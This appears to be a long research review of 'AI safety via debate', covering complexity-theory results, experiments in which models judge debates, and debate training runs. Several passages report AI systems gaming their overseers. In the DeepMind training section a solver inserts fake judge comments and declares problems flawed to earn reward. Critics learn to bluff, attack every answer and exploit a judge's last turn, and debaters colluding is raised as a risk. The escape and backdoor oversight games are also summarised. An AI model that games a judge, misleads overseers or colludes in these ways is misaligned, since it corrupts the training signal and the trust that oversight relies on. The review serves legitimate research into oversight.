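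If the verdict depends on a single step, a judge who gets that step wrong gets the whole debate wrong. The 2023 theorem allows for people who disagree at random, but not for questions that most people get wrong. Asking more raters doesn't help on those questions, because they share the mistake. Irving first asks whether the full, slow process of human reasoning that debate is meant to speed up would be safe, even with small changes. He then asks whether debate training produces something close to that process. Systematic bias can make the process itself unsafe, and then even perfectly played debates would be unsafe. He worries in particular about debates over AI-written safety research, since people like to think that a new safety scheme will work.

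### Learning from the judge's verdicts

A winning strategy is of little use if training never finds it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't yet know how their judge decides. Questions arrive one at a time. A proposer answers, a responder attacks the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. That verdict is the debaters' only feedback, and they are never told the true answer. The paper defines a debate learning dimension, d (unrelated to the number of levels above), as the number of wrong answers that the best cooperating pair of debaters would give in the worst case, using a strategy without randomness.

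They chose a cooperating pair because rivalry can get in the way of learning. In one example they constructed, opposed debaters can get half of all questions wrong, while a cooperating pair makes at most one mistake. The responder's goal also matters. Every responder loses every time against a perfect proposer, so a responder that minimises only its worst-case loss gains nothing by playing well. In another example, this leaves at least a quarter of all answers wrong on average, however long training continues. When the responder instead minimises avoidable losses, the expected total is at most 1.5 mistakes.

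These examples are artificial and don't show that language models would behave this way. Cooperation is also hard to arrange, because the pair's goal is to give as few wrong answers as possible, and a developer can't reward that directly without knowing the right answers.

The result about unreliable judges is more worrying, because it applies even to debaters who cooperate. If the judge gives a wrong verdict in k rounds, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answers and k of them are wrong, its error rate eventually falls to about the share of shown answers that are wrong, but in debate it may never fall that far. For a question type with a large d, a judge who is right 99% of the time could produce a model that is wrong much more than 1% of the time.

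### Has anyone solved obfuscated arguments?

The strongest claim of progress comes from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which describes its protocol as rewarding honesty even when the two AI systems have similar computing power. The paper emphasises that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. It rejects an argument from Alice that is too fragile, even if the argument is true. Alice needs only one stable argument for each answer, though, and training should teach her to look for it. The paper adds that people ought to be suspicious of conclusions that depend on the precise values of many rough judgements. One hope is that the fragile claims will mostly be mathematical, so that a computer could check them and debate could handle the rest.

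Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In comments on the announcement, she called the paper's title a bit misleading and said she expected it to be changed, but the July 2026 version has the same title. In her view, the problem had always been how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could already stay safe in 2020 by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would also ignore many good arguments. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 report.

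Jacob Pfau, then at UK AISI, replied that many people might not have realised that the problem affects only whether honest arguments can win, in which case the result should change their minds. He also asked whether Barnes's real concern was that Bob would be too large in practice. He thought debate's usefulness would depend on how efficiently it makes models more reliable on questions whose answers nobody can check. He proposed an experiment in which two debaters read a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, in front of a judge who can't see the proof. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment, so the paper's authors and their main critic held similar views.

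The stability condition also does not seem to get around the 2020 obstacle. Barnes and Christiano had already made an exception for arguments robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws, and stability is close to a precise version of that exception. The 2025 theorem removes the need for the judge to know which arguments are robust. An honest Alice can still win with a stable argument, and fragile arguments don't help her if she is dishonest.

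The complexity classes lead to a similar conclusion:

| Year | Debaters' computing power | What the judge can decide | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unlimited | PSPACE | Perfect play |
| 2019 | Unlimited | NEXP | Cross-examination |
| 2020 | Polynomial | MA | An argument short enough to write out |
| 2023 | Polynomial for the honest side | NP and MA, with human judgement as an oracle | An argument short enough to write out |
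| 2025 | Bob somewhat stronger than Alice | Problems where both "yes" and "no" have proofs of polynomial length | A stable argument that Alice fully understands |
| 2026 | Unlimited | PSPACE/poly, from O(log n) bits | Perfect play |

Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 theorem goes beyond the 2020 limit when the debaters have limited computing power. The 2025 protocol reduces the work of judging some arguments within that limit, but nobody has shown how to judge exponentially large ones with such debaters, as was originally hoped.

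Irving said in June 2026, a month before the corrected theorem appeared, that there was still no good solution. The correction probably wouldn't have changed his answer, because it repaired the stability condition without removing it.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Experiments might show that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or somebody might design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can quickly see whether a step in the proof of a primality test is wrong, but they can't see which range contains a factor of a huge number. A protocol that recognised this difference could accept long, fragile arguments from debaters who understand them. It still wouldn't help with knowledge that can't be backed by an argument people can follow, such as a translation skill that a model picked up from untranslated text. Lechner and colleagues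 think AI systems will surpass people more through this kind of learned knowledge than through raw computing power.

### Could the proofs have come earlier?

None of these proofs needed a better language model. The 2023 protocol relies on cross-examination, which OpenAI's team had described by early 2020. It also resembles an earlier suggestion that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance. The reply to that suggestion in 2020 was that debate would probably work this way in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still had to model human disagreement and work out the resources required, but theorists could have done that in 2021.

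The 2025 proof uses outcome indistinguishability, a way of making predictions that a given observer can't tell from the truth. Dwork and colleagues published the idea in 2021, so a similar proof was possible perhaps three years sooner. The 2026 work on how much a judge must read uses tools from the 1990s and earlier, and could have followed the 2018 paper directly. For the most recent work, Lechner and colleagues used ChatGPT and Claude to brainstorm some of their proofs and examples.

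The main evidence that early success would not have come easily is that Christiano, who understood the obstacle as well as anyone, left OpenAI to do theory and chose a different project. The error in the 2025 theorem also suggests that the problem is hard even for specialists.

Others could still work on the theory after OpenAI stopped. The work takes a few skilled people and very little money, and Irving was at DeepMind for most of the gap. But too few complexity theorists knew the problem existed, which UK AISI later tried to fix with grants. A small grant programme in 2021 might have brought the first two protocols forward by two or three years.

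There would have been a modest benefit, because the 2025 paper includes practical advice for experiments. It recommends giving the two debaters, Alice and Bob, different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Much of the earlier experimental work gave both debaters the same job, and they differed only in speaking order.

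## Debate between models without training

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so since 2023 most researchers have tested debate with language models in every role. Two copies of a strong model, not trained to debate, defend different answers, and a weaker model reads the exchange and picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where one model argues for a single answer, and with the judge answering alone. The studies' results differ mostly because their judges are allowed to see different information.

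### A text the judge can't see

Khan and colleagues also tried model judges in their debates about hidden stories, again with copies of GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters. To make the debaters more persuasive, they used best-of-N selection, generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another copy of GPT-4 Turbo rated most convincing.

| What the judge had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
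| The question only | 48% |
| One consultant | 54% |
| A debate | 76% |
| The whole story | 92.5% |

This apparently large gain is measured against a judge who has no access to the story and can only guess between two answers, so almost any true information about the plot would help. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters could only quote the story than when they could quote and argue, and did worst when the debaters argued without verified quotations. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the evidence, and the arguments may even have reduced it.

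Hiding the text from the judge is a reasonable model of some real problems. For example, nobody can read a million lines of code, and a debater could point to the ten that matter. But a person supervising a more capable system will often have all the relevant material and still not understand it, and quotations from it do little to help.

The benefit of debate disappeared when Khan and colleagues hid no information from the judge. In earlier trials, GPT-4 debated before a GPT-4 judge on ten standard question sets. Debate beat the best single-model method on only one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better with GPT-4's arguments than without them.

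### Nine tasks at Google DeepMind

In July 2024 Kenton and colleagues compared debate with and without a text hidden from the judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the study used four judges and nine tasks, with 128 questions from each task. Three tasks had a text that only the debaters could see. Five had no hidden text and covered school mathematics, logic, graduate-level science, general academic knowledge and common misconceptions. The last used questions with images.

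Debate beat ordinary consultancy throughout, but that is a low bar. The comparison with the judge alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate, with a hidden text | Debate, with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the results from the other two judges are the best guide to supervising a stronger model. Those two gained little or nothing from debate on tasks where no text was hidden from them. Even on the hidden-text tasks, every judge did better reading the text than reading a debate about it.

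The tasks explain most of the difference between the two studies, including the kinds of errors they found. In Khan's debates before human judges, the honest debater had chosen poor evidence in 67% of the cases that judges got wrong. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge had not used the point. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models had plenty of practice at answering questions but little at judging debates, in which case training the judge might help.

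In Kenton's open consultancy, the consultant chose its own answer. It was right on 84% of the text-only questions with no hidden information, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 84%. The judges tended to agree with the consultant whether or not it was right. In the equivalent debates, they accepted slightly fewer right answers but caught many more wrong ones. Overall accuracy was therefore no higher with debate, and for some judges it was lower. But catching mistakes would matter a lot if the verdicts were used for training, because a model rewarded for its mistakes will learn to repeat them.

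### A widening gap between judge and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger model widens. They treated oversight as a game between the two and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They took each model's general ability from a public ranking of chatbots and measured its skill in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding a backdoor in code, and preventing an AI system's escape in a simulated scenario.

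They then estimated the guard's chance of success when the final opponent was 400 points stronger in general ability. They let the guard work in stages, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape scenario, and they generally fell as the gap grew.

Debate's lead is misleading, because its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by choosing between two answers at random. The figures are also extrapolated from lines fitted to the results of single games, since nobody ran the whole chain of oversight.

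More encouragingly, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading judges when they debated. This could mean that a good judge will stay reliable against very persuasive debaters, or only that stronger judges already knew more of the answers, particularly on TruthfulQA, the main set of questions.

The flat result for debaters conflicts with Khan's finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction as Khan's, mainly where the judge could not see the text. A judge who has the facts depends less on how well the debaters present them. But access to the text can't fully explain the conflict, because Engels and colleagues saw a similarly flat pattern on questions about stories hidden from the judge. Khan's best-of-N selection may account for some of the remaining difference, as it produced a wider range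 of debaters and chose arguments for their effect on the judge.

### When a critic helps

The best results without a hidden text came in May 2026, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend something it thought false. The paper compared this with a setup in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

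The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so approving every solution earns a low score.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
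|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Elasky and colleagues think success requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a judge that checks the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. A larger model isn't automatically a better critic. Qwen3.5-35B was a good judge of Qwen3.5-122B, but as a critic it was less than one point better at classifying programs than the much smaller Qwen3-4B was alone.

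Adding a critic could even reduce how often a judge did its own checking. Among the cases gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it did its own checking in 82% with a consultant but only 31% in a debate. The three successful judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates they judged correctly.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three most capable pairings and failed in the other two, so general ability could explain the results just as well. The successful judges' final accuracy was also within about three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got similar labels by asking the critic directly. A separate judge is worth having if it can resist a critic that lies, but these critics had no incentive to lie.

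Later rounds of argument added little. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the first criticism reached the same verdict as judges of full debates in 94% to 99% of cases. Khan and colleagues had found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. This is one of the few points on which all three studies agree. The studies leave untested the most ambitious part of the 2018 proposal, which was to follow one dispute through many rounds.

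A judge's own questions may be a less dependable substitute for a critic. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had one model challenge another's answers to difficult science and general knowledge questions. The answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

### Letting the experts agree

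In July 2026 a group led from the University of Chicago proposed replacing debate with cooperation (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*). Two strong models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and after each exchange either could switch to the other's answer. A judge saw the whole discussion and gave a final answer.

The test used 620 expert-level questions on which two different models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. On average, they were right 62.1% of the time with the cooperative method, 49.2% with debate, and 57.0% when the two experts argued without seeing each other's work. Judges answering alone were right 19.6% of the time.

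The last figure makes every method look better than it is, because the judge alone had to choose from all the options, while the experts narrowed the choice to two, one of which was always right. Debate did no better than picking between those two at random, which would give 50%. The cooperative method did better than that, but always siding with the stronger expert in each pair would have given 64.6%, if the judge had known which expert that was.

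The judge also contributed very little to the method's success. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. This is efficient if both experts are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but it offers almost no protection if they make the same mistake or want to deceive the judge, which is the situation debate was designed for. Their results are still a reason for caution about weak judges, who couldn't make use of an adversarial exchange on these questions. With more capable judges, debate came out ahead by about three points.

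Jiang found that two separate experts beat debate, which seems to contradict Elasky and colleagues' finding that, on programming tasks, debate still beat consultancy with a second consultant. But Jiang's experts always disagreed, because the researchers chose questions they disagreed on, so the judge saw both sides even when the experts argued separately. Elasky's second consultant gave another argument for a solution without checking the first one. Elasky's judges could also test a criticism by working through the code or the puzzle, while Jiang's often lacked the knowledge to check anything. Carro's experiments, in which small models became less accurate after reading debates about facts, fit the same pattern.

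### Could models have debated in 2020?

Khan and colleagues could not have run their experiment with the language models of 2020. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and a typical story in the experiment had about 7,000. Shorter texts would have solved that problem, but the models would still have been poor debaters and worse judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, could not produce convincing debates even after they trained it on transcripts of human debates. They advised other researchers to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, because weaker models gave confusing results.

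OpenAI could have run a more limited experiment in 2020. Ethan Perez and colleagues had already run debates in 2019 between models that could only select passages from a text. Since Khan's judges did best with quotations alone, this method might have produced a positive result. That would have shown that models can find evidence, but it would have been a weak test of whether they can refute a misleading argument, and it would not have tested the problem of obfuscated arguments at all.

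In late 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable model did much better on difficult questions than people or the model did alone. They took this as an encouraging sign that researchers could study scalable oversight "with present models". However, their experiment had no opposing debater, and Anthropic's early attempts at debate were failing.

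GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model good enough for hidden-text debates. Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when they used it as a debater that year. But in Khan's first trial with human judges, in November 2023, debate beat consultancy with GPT-4 as the debater and no best-of-N selection, so the model was capable enough with suitable instructions. Debates with no hidden text gave marginal results in 2024 and clear gains only in 2026, though models from 2025 might have shown them if someone had tried the same design.

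On this evidence, stopping work on debate in 2020 did little to delay experiments between models. Khan and colleagues published less than a year after GPT-4 came out. A debate team that had stayed at OpenAI could have published several months earlier at most, or perhaps slightly more with early access to the model.

### What fixed models can't show about training

None of these experiments trains the models, so the debaters cannot learn what the judge gets wrong. A judge who is right 90% of the time against an untrained debater may be wrong in predictable ways the other 10%, and training would reward a debater for finding those errors.

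Using fixed models can also make debate look more effective than it is, because developers train chatbots to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that models told to defend a wrong answer often gave in. If the dishonest side always conceded, the judge would be right every time, but the experiment wouldn't test whether the judge could withstand a determined liar. Khan and colleagues chose questions with plausible wrong answers partly to reduce this problem.

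Testing models without training can also understate how well debate works. An untrained model may miss the weakest point in its opponent's argument or repeat itself in later turns. Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds made no difference in their 2024 tests, but thought they might help once models had learned to use them.

Best-of-N selection is a partial substitute for training, because it favours whatever convinces the judge. When Khan used it, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues chose from only four versions and saw no significant change in accuracy. Gould and colleagues (2026) used the method as a stand-in for debate training. Kenton and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Gould's team found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic against the proposer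 added little.

However, selection can only pick from arguments the model already produces, while training can teach it new ones. Sixteen attempts are unlikely to uncover a trick that would take thousands of rewarded debates to develop. The same is true of good habits, such as raising only objections that a judge can check.

These experiments also measure the judge's accuracy, but a developer cares more about whether the trained model gives better answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that more accurate labels don't guarantee better answers. Debate could also add little to a judge's accuracy at the start and still be valuable if it stops that accuracy from falling later. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate's main benefit appeared only as training went on.

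## Training models by debate

The 2018 proposal was for a training method, so testing it means training models with rewards for winning debates and seeing what they learn. Researchers first tried this with language models in 2023 and got modest results. In 2026 Google DeepMind found that debate limited the reward hacking that undermined ordinary training, but in a similar study, critic models learned to mislead the judge.

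### First attempts, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's 2023 training runs used versions of Claude 2 and questions about stories the judge couldn't see. A model wrote one argument for each of two answers. The judge scored both answers, and the winning argument received the difference between the scores as a reward, while the losing one received it as a penalty. Unlike most later judges, this one was also trained, using the correct answers to the training questions.

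On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge given the same training but no debates stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of every strength, so the improvement came from training the judge. The debaters became more convincing, but judges were not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Ansh Radhakrishnan, who ran the experiments, suspected that the cause was the models' limited ability, not a fault in debate.

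In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find that training the debaters helped the judge. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the same kind of question. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned to give well-calibrated probabilities and then left unchanged. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although their rewards didn't depend on which answer was correct. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

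By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Debaters that did well with the tuned judge also did well with an ordinary GPT-4o as judge. This was much less true of consultants, which had probably learned the quirks of the tuned judge.

Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read two consultants defending opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Single-round debates, which allowed no replies, produced equally accurate verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues think the opponent may have helped mainly during training, because an unsupported claim looks weak beside a well-supported one.

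In both studies, the researchers told the debaters which answer to defend, so training could make them better advocates but couldn't improve their answers. Both studies also relied on a judge that hadn't read the story. An effect was barely detectable with models from 2023, so there was little chance of detecting one with models from 2020.

### DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues let a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class choose its own answer. As the solver, it wrote solutions to problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. As the critic, it read a solution and argued that the solution was wrong. In both roles, it could reason privately before writing anything the judge would see.

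The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers froze so it couldn't adapt to the debaters. It gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was right. If it accepted the answer in six of the eight, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

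Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other sources of reward. One was ordinary RLAIF, in which the same judge read the solution without any criticism. The other was an automatic check against the known answer, which gives an approximate ceiling. They measured progress against the known answers in all three conditions, but used those answers to train the model only in the automatic-check condition.

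| Source of the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training with known answers produced accuracy 4.7 points higher than RLAIF, and training by debate produced accuracy 2.1 points higher than RLAIF. Debate therefore recovered about 45% (2.1 / 4.7) of the accuracy RLAIF lost by relying on the judge instead of known answers.

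That percentage is less certain than it looks, because it is a ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other figures stayed the same, the percentage would be only 23%. It also depends on a ceiling that comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

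### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

Under RLAIF, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. Under debate, accuracy took longer to peak, but it levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and stayed there. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers sees only the reward, and so would probably continue RLAIF training well past the best point. Comparing peaks therefore overstates how well RLAIF would do in practice, since the developer would reach 72.6% only by happening to stop at the right moment.

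The researchers also tracked how reliable the judge's verdicts were, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because once the solver is right 75% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is also right 75% of the time but provides no useful training signal. The judge's score fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed level for much longer under debate.

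Under RLAIF, the solver fooled the judge with crude tricks. It inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or from a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly accepted the solver's claims without checking them. Under debate, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks.

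Other researchers have seen a judge fail even more badly without an opponent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model was trained on school arithmetic problems with its own verdicts as the reward. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The answers also fooled judges from other model families. After one round of training, judges from three families unanimously accepted 255 answers that they had not unanimously accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. Adding more judges may therefore be a poor substitute for adding an opponent.

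Such tricks also carry over easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, reward hacking began sooner. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, a few problems on which the judge can be fooled might spoil training on many others.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than the ordinary method. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. These failures make it less likely that any change to the judge's task would have worked as well as adding a critic.

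However, some of debate's stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a lower learning rate, which could delay reward hacking even without a critic. A solver trained alone at the same learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

### Critics that mislead the judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment, also published in 2026, in which the judge did worse. The proposals became more accurate during training, and with a weak judge they improved more than they did in training without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve the proposal in the first and attack it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

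Proposals improved even though the judge got worse, because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and depended on which did better than the others. If the judge accepts one correct proposal in five and one wrong proposal in twenty, a correct proposal still receives four times as much reward on average. The proposer stops learning only when the critic beats correct and wrong proposals equally often.

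| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to a difficult school competition | Harder questions from MATH, an older test |
| Model trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose |
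| Judge | Stable for much longer than under RLAIF | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model had largely mastered its problems before training began. They think this is why Wells's team restricted the model's reasoning, which made the experiment less realistic. DeepMind's model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

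The length of the critiques probably matters at least as much, because DeepMind's critic also misled the judge when it had no length limit. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, since the judge tended to favour longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. In response, the researchers stated a word limit in the prompt and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy held up.

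The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Kenton and colleagues themselves think that debate training will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players. A word limit is a blunt restriction, because a critic with 150 words can point to a missing case in a proof but may not have room to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge.

Telling the critic to be honest did not help. One of DeepMind's prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding usually earned it no reward. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

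DeepMind's team is willing to accept a dishonest critic because developers using the model would keep only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues, writing for a wider audience, compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whatever the facts. Accepting a dishonest critic is reasonable if only the solver matters, but the same weights play both roles, so the model that developers would release has also practised bluffing. The team wants debate mainly because bad behaviour rewarded in training can spread to other situations, yet it has not studied whether debate training makes a model more or less deceptive outside debates.

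A fixed critic would avoid teaching the model to bluff, but researchers disagree about whether it would work. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. Selection experiments by Gould and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Alignment, suggest that it may not need to, since optimising the critic added little. Gould's team generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and favoured whichever did best with the judge.

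On programming problems, choosing solutions that the judge favoured made them less accurate, and adding an ordinary critic was enough to remove this effect. Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the question settled. Its main experiments used only 28 problems, and selecting answers one problem at a time can't reveal a trick that a model learns on some problems and applies to all of them. DeepMind's runs could reveal such tricks, so they are better evidence about training, but they were preliminary too.

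### Tasks without known answers

Mathematics was a sensible choice for these experiments because known answers let researchers see when the judge was being fooled. Kenton and colleagues give writing maintainable code and doing open-ended research as examples of tasks that lack such answers. On these "fuzzy" tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Elasky and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results with code and puzzles. The judge would probably also make more mistakes, and Lechner and colleagues' theory suggests that those mistakes could disproportionately harm learning.

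Setting the rules would also be harder on fuzzy tasks, which have no known answers. DeepMind's team knew that unlimited critiques were harmful partly because it could see the solver's accuracy collapse. Without known answers, a developer would still notice a critic that won every debate, but might miss milder damage. The team suggests checking against a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge but miss any that fool both, and the arithmetic experiment gives some reason to expect tricks that fool both.

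In one way, mathematics may have made debate look worse than it would on other tasks. The judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number, so a judge that accepted the critic's objection might still have had to solve the problem itself. On tasks where the reasoning matters more than the answer, showing that one step is wrong could be enough.

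### Models much stronger than the judge

The gap in ability between DeepMind's solver and judge was small compared with the one that may eventually separate AI systems from people. The judge could solve two-thirds of the problems alone, and the solver never solved much more than three-quarters. Both came from the same family of models, so they may have had similar strengths and weaknesses.

Kenton and colleagues widened the gap by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge did worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also reply. With a critique and a reply, it trained the solver to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with only a critique. This is the best evidence so far that extra rounds help a weaker judge during training. Adding a reply did not help the normal judge.

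The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver answered with capital letters and accusations. Longer debates may still help a weak judge if they give it more chances to notice something true, but nobody has shown that this would hold for much more capable debaters.

The researchers also tested whether debate could correct a model that started out trying to mislead. They told the solver to give wrong answers, and training restored it to about its usual peak accuracy, with or without a critic. In one early attempt the model wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that overcoming an instruction in a prompt is an easy test. A model with settled aims of its own might behave differently. Two such debaters could also collude to fool the judge, and debate gives an accurate reward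 only if both sides try to win.

### Would either study have met obfuscated arguments?

Neither experiment was likely to produce the problem that stopped OpenAI's team. DeepMind's judge could read the whole solution and often work out the answer itself. The critic also seems to have been able to recognise mistakes, since in a separate run it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the researchers rewarded it using the known answers.

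Recognising a wrong answer is easier than finding the faulty step, though. A critic can solve the problem another way, get a different number, and still not know where the first solution went wrong, as happened to Barnes in the debate about the two water pipes. DeepMind's critic learned only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change, but they did not investigate the cause.

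Researchers could look for the problem in transcripts of such debates by counting how often the critic rejects a wrong answer without naming a real error. They could then check whether this becomes more common with longer problems or more training. Arnesen and colleagues had already warned that stronger debaters might learn to confuse the judge with such arguments.

Guan and Hou (2026) made the one small attempt so far to train models on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that theorists designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, they report that their models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. They blame a mismatch between what the game rewards in theory and what reinforcement learning finds in practice, and argue that model size can't fully explain the failure. But the result is weak evidence against the protocol, because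 they used models with about a billion parameters on questions about passages thousands of words long, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training.

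## Task decomposition, from teams of people to language models

Ought spent 2018 and 2019 testing whether people could solve problems by working through a tree of subquestions. They usually couldn't, partly for reasons that later applied to language models too. Once models made decomposition easy, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all used it, with measurable benefits. Researchers have done much less to test Ought's main reason for pursuing decomposition, which was that systems built from small, supervised steps would be safer than systems trained on results.

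### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought's main software for these experiments, Mosaic, made people work through a tree of questions and answers. Ought also started a looser project, Relay, to see what strategies people would come up with without that structure (Ought 2018). The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of OpenAI's 2018 paper on amplification.

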